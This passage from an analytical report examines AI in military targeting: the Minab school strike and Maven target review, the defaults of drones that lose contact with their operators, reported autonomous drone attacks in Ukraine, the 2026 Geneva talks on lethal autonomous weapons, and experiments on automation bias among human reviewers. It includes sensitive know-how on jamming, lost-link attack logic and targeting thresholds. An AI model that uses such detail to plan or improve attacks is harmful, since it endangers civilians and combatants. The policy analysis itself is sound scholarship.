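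A rule based on an entry's age would send many valid targets back to analysts, and commanders would complain about the work. The rule would also fail if analysts only reopened the entry and renewed its date, as may have happened here, so each review would need a recent image or some other new source.

A random check could show whether the list was reliable. If 2 per cent of 1,000 entries were wrong, a thorough check of 100 chosen at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. The check would have only a 10 per cent chance of including the school, but finding any mistake would give a commander a reason to doubt the other 900 entries.

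Unlike the presumption of civilian status, which applies only in cases of doubt, the duty to take feasible steps to verify a target applies to every planned attack. Searching public listings for a building that had stood in the same place for years was surely feasible.

### Proposals to redesign review

On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing came four months after the Pentagon's inspector general issued findings on the civilian-harm programme. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing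 was better suited to examining the general argument about human control than the disputed facts of Minab.

The Minab strike considerably supports the witnesses' argument. If the people who approved the target at each stage all relied on the same entry, their approvals were not independent checks, and an extra signature would not have changed that.

The House's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026) comes closer to the problem. It would require a second source for AI-generated targets, and the requirement would last five years. But the faulty source at Minab was a database entry made by people, and a commander who compared Maven's recommendation with that entry would have found that they agreed. The bill would need to require a source that is recent and independent of the original identification, whether or not it uses AI.

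War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Software could do this for 1,000 targets faster than people can. The article also warns of a "triage trap", in which AI decides which options a commander ever sees. A red team would have the same problem if it drew on the same database as the system it was testing, so it would need access to new images and public records. Staff would also need time to answer its objections.

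The article is mostly about a different kind of judgement, whether a strike would be lawful or wise. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers the first question and a policy adviser considers the second. Both advisers are useful, but neither would have saved the school unless someone had first identified the building as a school.

### The military case for a fast opening

The Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before Tehran could respond. The IRGC's naval force was a high-priority target because it can threaten shipping in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. A slower opening might have given Iran time to move its launchers, disperse its boats or attack American forces, which could also have cost lives. According to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Hegseth told senators in the spring that "we absolutely have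 to stay ahead" and named "targeting cycles" among the uses of AI.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made a related argument about weapons at a Senate hearing in May. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he said the Pentagon's autonomy directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. His examples were systems that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors that hit a missile in its first 90 seconds, and speed matters for both.

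It matters much less for checking a building, which cannot move. The United States also chose the day the war began, so it could have finished the checks first or left doubtful sites for the second day. Commanders could reasonably reply that a secret plan may have to start at short notice and that the naval compound was worth hitting at once. That would justify striking the compound's military buildings early, but it does not explain why nobody had checked the school in the years before.

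### What the reviewers had, and what they could do

On the first of the four questions, information, Minab was a failure of access. The 2019 remarks, the commercial images and the school's website all existed outside Maven, but the remarks never reached the target database and nobody seems to have looked for the rest. One person quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* said the targeting material was "obviously old info". If its age was obvious before the strike, a reviewer could have stopped and asked for a new picture, though the remark may partly reflect hindsight.

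The shortage of time came from Washington and affected only the last stage of a years-long process. An extra day would have helped the reviewers only if they had spent it looking at something new.

Lawyers and commanders seem to have had enough authority in principle, since they could remove a target or send it back. The civilian-harm staff could not use what influence they had because nobody brought them into the planning. No public account describes anyone objecting to the target before the strike, which fits the view that nobody suspected a mistake.

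The investigators may already have most of the records they need, but they have not published how many proposed targets reviewers rejected before 28 February, or why. If reviewers removed dozens of outdated sites, the review process was working and the school was a rare error, but if they removed almost none from a list compiled over decades, other entries were probably wrong too.

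## Drones that lose contact with their operators, and the Geneva talks

People could have checked the Minab school at any time, but nobody saw a reason to. When a drone has lost contact with its operator, however, its software may flag a target as uncertain when nobody is available to review it. The drone's next action then depends on the instructions it was given before take-off.

### How jamming breaks the link

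Pilots fly many small attack drones by radio. The drone sends video to the pilot on one channel and receives commands on another. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the commands.

A jammer usually has the advantage of being closer to the drone than the operator is. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres away, the jammer's noise is about 400 times as strong as the operator's commands when it reaches the drone. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency reduce the jammer's advantage, but it grows as the drone nears a defended target. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when the drone descends. Contact is therefore most likely to fail just before the attack, when an operator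 would most want to check the target again.

An enemy may also jam satellite navigation, which makes it harder for the drone to determine its position even if the link to the pilot still works. Some drones compensate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Others avoid radio control. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) notes that some pilots use fibre-optic cables and that some drones fly to preset coordinates. A cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the drone's range and can break.

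### Five possible defaults

A drone normally treats the link as lost when it has received no valid signal for a set time. Enemy jamming, a hill in the way and the operator's death all produce the same silence, so one default response has to cover all of them.

| Default | What the drone does | Has a person chosen the particular target? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Ends the attack by landing, disarming or crashing somewhere empty | No attack takes place | The force loses the drone, and the target escapes |
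| Return | Flies back towards its launch point | No attack takes place | It needs battery power and navigation, and may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Loiter | Circles and waits for contact | Yes, if contact resumes and the operator decides | The battery runs down, so the drone needs a second default |
| Continue | Attacks the target the operator chose before contact failed | Yes, but nobody can withdraw the choice | The scene may change, or the software may follow the wrong object |
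| Search | Attacks whatever matches its programmed categories | No, a person has chosen only the categories and the area | Nobody reviews the identification |

AI is most often used in these attacks to guide a drone to a target that has already been chosen. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a summary of earlier New York Times reporting, describes Ukrainian drones that resist jamming and need no operator in the final stage. The pilot marks a vehicle, and the software follows it for the rest of the flight.

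If an operator picks the target and software follows it after contact is lost, a person has still decided on that particular target, but the decision gets older as the drone flies. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and little will usually change in that time. Five kilometres takes three minutes. In Kabul, a child was visible in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, so three minutes is long enough for a decision to become wrong. If two similar trucks cross paths, the software can also switch to the one the operator did not choose.

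Designers can combine the defaults. A drone might continue if the operator chose the target less than 15 seconds ago, and otherwise loiter for five minutes, then abort. This rule is easy to program because it needs only a clock, which an enemy cannot jam.

Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft that lost communications could not select and engage a target unless an authorised operator had already chosen it. The department dropped this rule in 2023. The directive's general clause on operator input remains, but it may not apply to a drone still within its permitted area and time.

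### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed publicly that ten drones had killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding on the targets. The attack took place about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, a Ukrainian summary of his interview with the technology site Ars Technica, gives the most detail. The team programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres to the front line in about ten minutes. The drones then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they were to find and attack any enemy object in a set area.

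These drones were probably out of contact with their operators on purpose. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes them as cut off from their link. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), they cut the link themselves, while РБК-Україна describes a mission that required radio silence. The last account fits best, because the team had programmed the flight and the search in advance. If that account is right, the search was planned and was not a fallback after jamming.

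There is no video of the attack. Piloted drones later filmed a destroyed truck and the bodies of several soldiers in the area. This footage is reasonable evidence that something hit them, but it does not show which weapon did. Ukrainian forces were counterattacking in the area at the time, so other weapons could have caused some of the damage. The footage also cannot show whether the software attacked anything it should not have.

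Kyiv has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially bars AI from the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy now runs Aero Center, which had no connection to the test and is developing interceptor drones that need an operator's final command. He may benefit from the publicity, but he also played down the result, calling it a single experiment that nobody adopted more widely. РБК-Україна says such tests are rare because of legal limits, the planning they need, and the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops.

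### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second incident is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* in Tom's Hardware. The drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

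Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that no pilot was flying the fatal drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone emitted no radio signals. This is strong evidence against a live pilot, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either.

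Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. The computers were not encrypted, so investigators could see terrain pictures for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects the drone was to recognise and attack. Kramer reports that these included propane tanks.

All of this comes from one side in the war. Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article. Independent evidence therefore confirms the type of computer Russia was using, but not what the software did on 6 July.

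Whether this drone is fully autonomous, as it is usually described, also depends on what counts as its target. Human operators chose the petrol station, and the software was to choose an object there, most likely a propane tank. If the tank was the target, the software selected it. But the Pentagon's directive would arguably allow the station to count as the target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous, because a person selected the station and the software chose only where to hit it.

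The human choice did not protect anyone. Local air-defence officials said that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. The three people died because the drone hit a wall, so the case provides little evidence of how well its software recognised targets. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, but might then have hit the station instead.

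This drone had no link to an operator, so, as dev.ua points out, electronic warfare had no control channel to attack. The designers had avoided jamming by giving up any chance of recalling the drone. The city's defenders have started propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. That may save the tanks, but it also makes it harder to predict what a drone will hit instead.

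Ukraine has continued its own experiments despite its official position. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the Times that Ukrainian forces had recently tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, against fuel storage and military equipment. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

### The case for attacking without a link

If every drone aborted when it lost contact, anyone with a good jammer could stop an attack, and the troops who needed that attack might die. Piloted drones also put their crews at risk, and Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. These are strong reasons to let a drone continue to a target its pilot has already chosen.

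The case for letting a drone search for targets after it loses contact is weaker. Some experts told the Times that AI weapons could be safer than artillery because a shell cannot detect what it will hit. A drone that holds its fire when it finds no matching target may do less harm than a barrage over the same area. But a gunner decides where the shells fall, whereas a searching drone could fly past an empty trench and attack an ambulance that it misidentified as an army truck. A soldier who wants to surrender may also look much like one who is still fighting.

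The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. The company could also enable automatic firing but has not done so because of the risk to friendly troops.

The model used earlier for Project Maven shows how a lost link can lower the certainty required for an attack. With the same invented penalties, 20 for a missed target and 1,000 for a wrongful strike, software should ask a person unless it is at least 99.9 per cent sure. Without a link it cannot ask, so it must either attack or drop the case. Attacking then has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of a valid target is above 1,000/1,020, or about 98 per cent. Software that is 99 per cent sure should therefore ask when it has a link and attack when it does not, although the evidence is the same. If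 a missed target carried the same penalty as a wrongful strike, the threshold without a link would fall to 50 per cent.

A drone designed only to minimise expected losses would therefore attack more readily when jammed. A commander who did not want this would have to forbid it explicitly.

Limits on time and area can make a search less dangerous. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and has ten minutes of battery left can reach any point within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. With one minute left, it can reach only about three square kilometres. A commander may know that no civilians remain in a stretch of front line that small, but can hardly know this about the larger area.

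### What the expert group agreed

States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording let states discuss what a treaty might contain without agreeing to adopt one.

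The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a working draft. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also said states should not make or acquire lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures.

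The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) covered the agreement, but delegates discussed it in open session the following week. The chair's summary appears in an automatic and unofficial transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirm that the law of war applies to it. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law, and explain how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

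The new phrase, "control and human judgment", omits "context-appropriate" and no longer has "human" before "control". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy said people exercise the control "directly or indirectly".

Türkiye stated a narrower interpretation. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. This interpretation does not bind other states, but the elements could hardly require constant direct control if they also allow indirect control.

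Several states regretted what the group had left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and other changes, some of them fundamental. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. All three still joined the consensus.

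### The November review conference

The treaty's review conference, which met in Geneva for five days in November 2026, had to make the next decision. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach.

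The compromise gives the expert group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, as Anews explains. The conference chose "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

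The states that wanted a treaty made a real concession in accepting the change of verb, because it lets opponents argue in 2028 that nobody agreed to negotiate one. But the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument, while the new one is for the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

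The main states had explained their positions in September. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. The United States praised the agreed elements but wanted more time, more meetings each year and specialist subgroups to work out how existing law applies. India also favoured further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Britain wanted a mandate that built on the results and could win broad support. China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate.

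Austria replied that another mandate only to hold discussions would settle nothing. South Africa and Switzerland also wanted negotiations. France was willing to negotiate but would accept less. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days a year if it was only going to repeat its discussions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the November outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" and, according to Anews, complained that the conference had excluded observers from many of the discussions.

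Campaigners could also turn to the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a resolution. More than 160 states backed a resolution on these weapons there in 2023, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. In October 2026, 163 states supported a text in the Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiating an instrument. States could negotiate a treaty faster there, but it would bind only those that joined. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them outside the convention, because splitting the discussions among several forums could deepen divisions.

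### Applying the elements to a lost link

A drone that aborts, returns or loiters after losing contact raises no difficulty under the agreed elements, because it attacks nobody unless an operator regains contact. A drone that continues to a target its operator recently chose should also satisfy the elements, because a person has judged that target and the likely effects are fairly easy to foresee.

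As delegates described them, the elements support arguments both for and against the search default. A commander could argue that choosing the area, time limit and categories of target before launch is indirect control, and on Türkiye's reading that may be enough. A state that wanted stricter rules could answer that no human had judged whether a particular truck was military. The elements would probably exclude a search so wide that nobody could foresee its effects, which is a useful limit but still leaves a great deal to each commander's discretion.

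The test near Chasiv Yar shows how much latitude states still have, because Ukraine could say that it understood the drones' likely effects in a set area on an active front. The Red Cross's proposal would have banned the test if the software was meant to select people, as Kokhanovskyy's account suggests. In Zaporizhzhia the more basic problem was the choice of a petrol station as a target. The law already forbids attacks on civilian objects, and a drone in constant contact with its operator could have carried out the same unlawful order.

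An instrument would settle most of the question if it allowed a weapon without contact to attack only a target that a person has already selected, and only for a short time after that selection. The Pentagon operated under something close to the first half of this rule for a decade. Russia would probably object, since it wants states to choose their own forms of control, and Ukraine might too while it is fighting under heavy jamming. An exception for defence against incoming missiles and drones would answer part of the military objection.

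Such a rule would be hard to enforce. An inspector can see whether a drone has an antenna but not what it will do when the signal stops, and a software update could change that behavior overnight. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some of the drones failed to explode and their computers were not encrypted, but Russia could easily start encrypting them.

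## Experiments on people who review machine advice

When a drone keeps its link to its operator, or software at a headquarters ranks possible targets, a person can review the uncertain cases. There is little evidence from wars of how well people do this, because militaries rarely publish the recommendations their reviewers rejected. In experiments, researchers know the right answers, so they can count the reviewers' mistakes. Most of these researchers test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it or to overlook what the machine does not report. Some also test for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is sound.

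### Random advice about drone targets

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a robot whose advice was random. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

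The robot had told participants that it could process such pictures but might make mistakes. It actually processed nothing, and it disagreed with them in half the rounds, regardless of the right answer. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They never told participants whether an answer was correct.

The first experiment had 135 undergraduates. They reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement, little better than chance. In the second experiment, 423 American adults took part online. They reversed their answers 67.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

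These drops in accuracy apply only to the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over the whole task, the robot's advice, which contained no information, probably lowered accuracy by about half as much, roughly nine percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students reversed themselves about as often for a robot on a screen as for one in the room with them. In the online experiment, participants reversed themselves 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine gave its advice in a text box, against 67.9 per cent for the most humanlike version. The result is therefore more relevant to targeting software than it might seem from an experiment with a robot.

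Participants still used some of their own judgement. They were less likely to change their answer if it had been right at first, and less likely to change it from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Those who thought the robot was better had good reason to defer to it, and without feedback they had no reliable way to discover that they were wrong.

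Holbrook and colleagues did not include a group that got the same advice from a human, so people may give way to any partner who disagrees. They also adjusted the task to leave participants unsure, and they say the task does not resemble real military procedure. The reversal rates are therefore poor estimates of how often an analyst would give way. But the reversals happened even though every participant had first made an independent judgement and had been told that the final decision was theirs.

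### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compared machine advice with human advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

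Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing, perhaps because they expected even unfinished software to do better than a half-trained person.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that the chance of people switching their answers after AI advice rose and then fell with experience of AI, which was measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and practical use. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for people with the least experience, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introduction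 to AI could leave a reviewer more trusting than no introduction at all. The survey cannot establish this, because the researchers measured what people already knew and did not teach anyone.

The upper end of the curve is also uncertain, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to 0.86, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

A bigger difficulty is that switching was not always a mistake, because the suggestion was often right. Most respondents were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, and somebody who is guessing loses little by taking advice. People with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice only 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

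### West Point cadets

Later work by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft differ from the public, although the two had defended surveying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect a difference. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

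The most useful results come from the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3) for the young civilians. Both estimates account for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

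They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a crude measure of ability. The civilians also answered in 2022, when people had less experience of AI tools, and they came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit.

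The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the civilians' rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible in ordinary life. But in the experiment the "well tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had randomised who was right. The cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on accuracy, and a software vendor could supply a similar label.

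The exact switching rates are also in doubt. The paper's text gives overall rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, but its tables give 14 and 23 per cent. On either set of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This looks doubtful. The paper describes a count of rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and gives a total of 516 for the cadets. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, so there were only about 524 easier rounds with advice. The count therefore seems to include almost all of them, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets had no reason to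 switch in those rounds, so counting them as algorithm aversion would greatly inflate the rate.

For a similar reason, the 8.3 per cent figure looks too low as a measure of review. It counts only cadets who changed to a wrong answer, so it misses any who had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer. If cadets were wrong on their own in 23 per cent of rounds, as in practice, they agreed with about three in ten of the AI's wrong suggestions. By comparison, the imperfect reviewer in the Project Maven example approved only one false alarm in ten.

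### How far the results apply to trained analysts

None of these participants was a working intelligence analyst, and it would be a mistake to use the results from undergraduates to predict what a targeting cell will do. An analyst usually knows the region and the equipment, can ask for another sensor and is one of several people who will examine the case. Holbrook and colleagues showed their volunteers a picture for less than a second. The West Point results partly support this objection, since the group with military training switched to wrong answers less than half as often.

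But some features of real work could make analysts more vulnerable than the volunteers. The researchers made the advice wrong about half the time, so doubting it was often right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good targeting program might be right for days at a time, giving its users little practice at spotting its errors.

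Analysts also get less feedback than participants in many studies of trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a typical design, in which people sort factory goods with the help of an automated aid and learn after each decision whether the item was faulty. The paper also notes that people trust more accurate aids more. An analyst who approves a strike on a van, by contrast, may never learn who was in it. The drone experiment gave no feedback, so in this respect it is closer to targeting than the factory task is.

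Military training can also encourage trust in machines, as it did among the Patriot crews. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could require staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A well-calibrated officer would then have to break the rules to act on a doubt.

Most of the other evidence from military samples concerns attitudes to AI, and is weaker than evidence of how officers use its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in the US military by Paul Lushenko and an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and summarise the findings as trust in AI in theory, combined with conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

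In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants who had a robot adviser often questioned its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. People may well defend their moral views more firmly than their memory of a picture. They may also fail to notice how much the advice has influenced them, and written comments cannot rule that out.

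A better experiment would give serving analysts their usual software and sources, insert errors at a realistic rate, and compare their decisions with those of similar analysts who had no machine advice. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues wrote that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI was limited.

### How much the reviewer contributes

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much of the final decision comes from the reviewer, which error rates don't show. The measure uses entropy, which in information theory is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. Entropy is 1 bit when a strike and no strike are equally likely, and 0 when the decision is always the same.

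The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the entropy of the final decision, H(Z), for someone who does not know what the software recommended.
2. Work out the entropy that remains once that person learns the recommendation, H(Z|Y).
3. Divide the second figure by the first: responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

A result of 0 means that the decision can be predicted with certainty from the recommendation, so the reviewer has added nothing. A result of 1 means that knowing the recommendation does not help predict the decision.

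Suppose the software recommends a strike in half of all cases, and the reviewer rejects advice to strike as often as advice not to strike. Half of the final decisions are then strikes, so their entropy, H(Z), is 1 bit. If the reviewer rejects the advice in a fraction q of cases, the entropy that remains once the advice is known is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q). With two rejections in 100 cases, that is about 0.11 + 0.03, or 0.14 bits.

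| Departures from the software's advice | Reviewer's share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 2 in 100 | 14% |
| 10 in 100 | 47% |
| 30 in 100 | 88% |
| 50 in 100 | 100% |

The share also depends on whether the reviewer or the software is more accurate. Suppose the reviewer would be right 80 per cent of the time without help, makes mistakes unrelated to the software's, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. If the software is right only 70 per cent of the time, the reviewer should rely on their own judgement whenever the two disagree. They will disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and the reviewer's share is about 96 per cent.

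If the software is right 99 per cent of the time, it is about 25 times as likely as the reviewer to be right when they disagree. A sensible reviewer therefore always defers to it, and the share of its judgements that the reviewer overrules falls to zero. The reviewer has full authority and is using it well, but the commander could remove them without changing any decisions.

In the full model the change is more gradual, because evidence can be strong or weak. Douer and Meyer compare the sensitivity of the person and the software, or how well each tells real targets from things that resemble them. In their worked example, the human share fell below 20 per cent once the software was more than twice as sensitive as the person, and was close to zero once it was more than three times as sensitive.

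The human share can rise again if the reviewer and the software's designers disagree about which errors matter most. With software three times as sensitive, very different preferences raised the share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. An officer who feared killing civilians far more than the designers did would therefore reject more of the software's advice. Whether the person was in the loop or on the loop made no difference, though the model ignores time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

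By their measure, a reviewer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. One who investigated every case for an hour and agreed each time would score zero, the same as one who clicked "accept" without looking. A low score is therefore a reason to check how the reviewer works, but it does not prove carelessness.

The model also assumes a rational reviewer who knows how good the software is and has information the software lacks. If the reviewer has only the image the software analyzed, the true share is probably smaller than the model predicts.

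Laboratory evidence gives the model some support. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports that people's measured share of responsibility was close to the prediction in most conditions, but not when less accurate participants used an accurate system. People also felt less responsible as the system improved, so they seem to have had some sense of how little they were adding.

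*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the approach to past events, including a single decision. An inquiry into a mistaken strike could use such a measure. But the method assumes that the people and the software behave consistently over time, which would be hard to defend for a model that developers keep retraining, as they did with Maven.

### Proposed remedies

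A common proposal is to have reviewers judge each case before they see the machine's advice. All the participants in the drone and aircraft experiments did so, and many still changed correct answers to wrong ones. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still have reduced these errors. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which prompts to think analytically reduced overtrust. They suggest a compulsory pause for thought, or advice that appears only on request, but they tested neither on decisions about killing.

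Recording a reviewer's first judgement could be valuable even if the reviewer later defers to the software. Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time, an analyst is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, including four of the software's five errors. Searching for new evidence after every disagreement would give the force a chance to catch all four, whereas an analyst who always deferred to the software would catch none. The force would also have to search in 19 cases where the software was right, which may be too many when sensors are scarce.

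Researchers have tested only general statements about reliability. The robot in the drone experiment told people it could make mistakes, and they still followed it more often than not. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as well tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. The description had a larger effect on the cadets, although it was no guide to accuracy. None of these experiments attached a confidence score to each case, as Maven does. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

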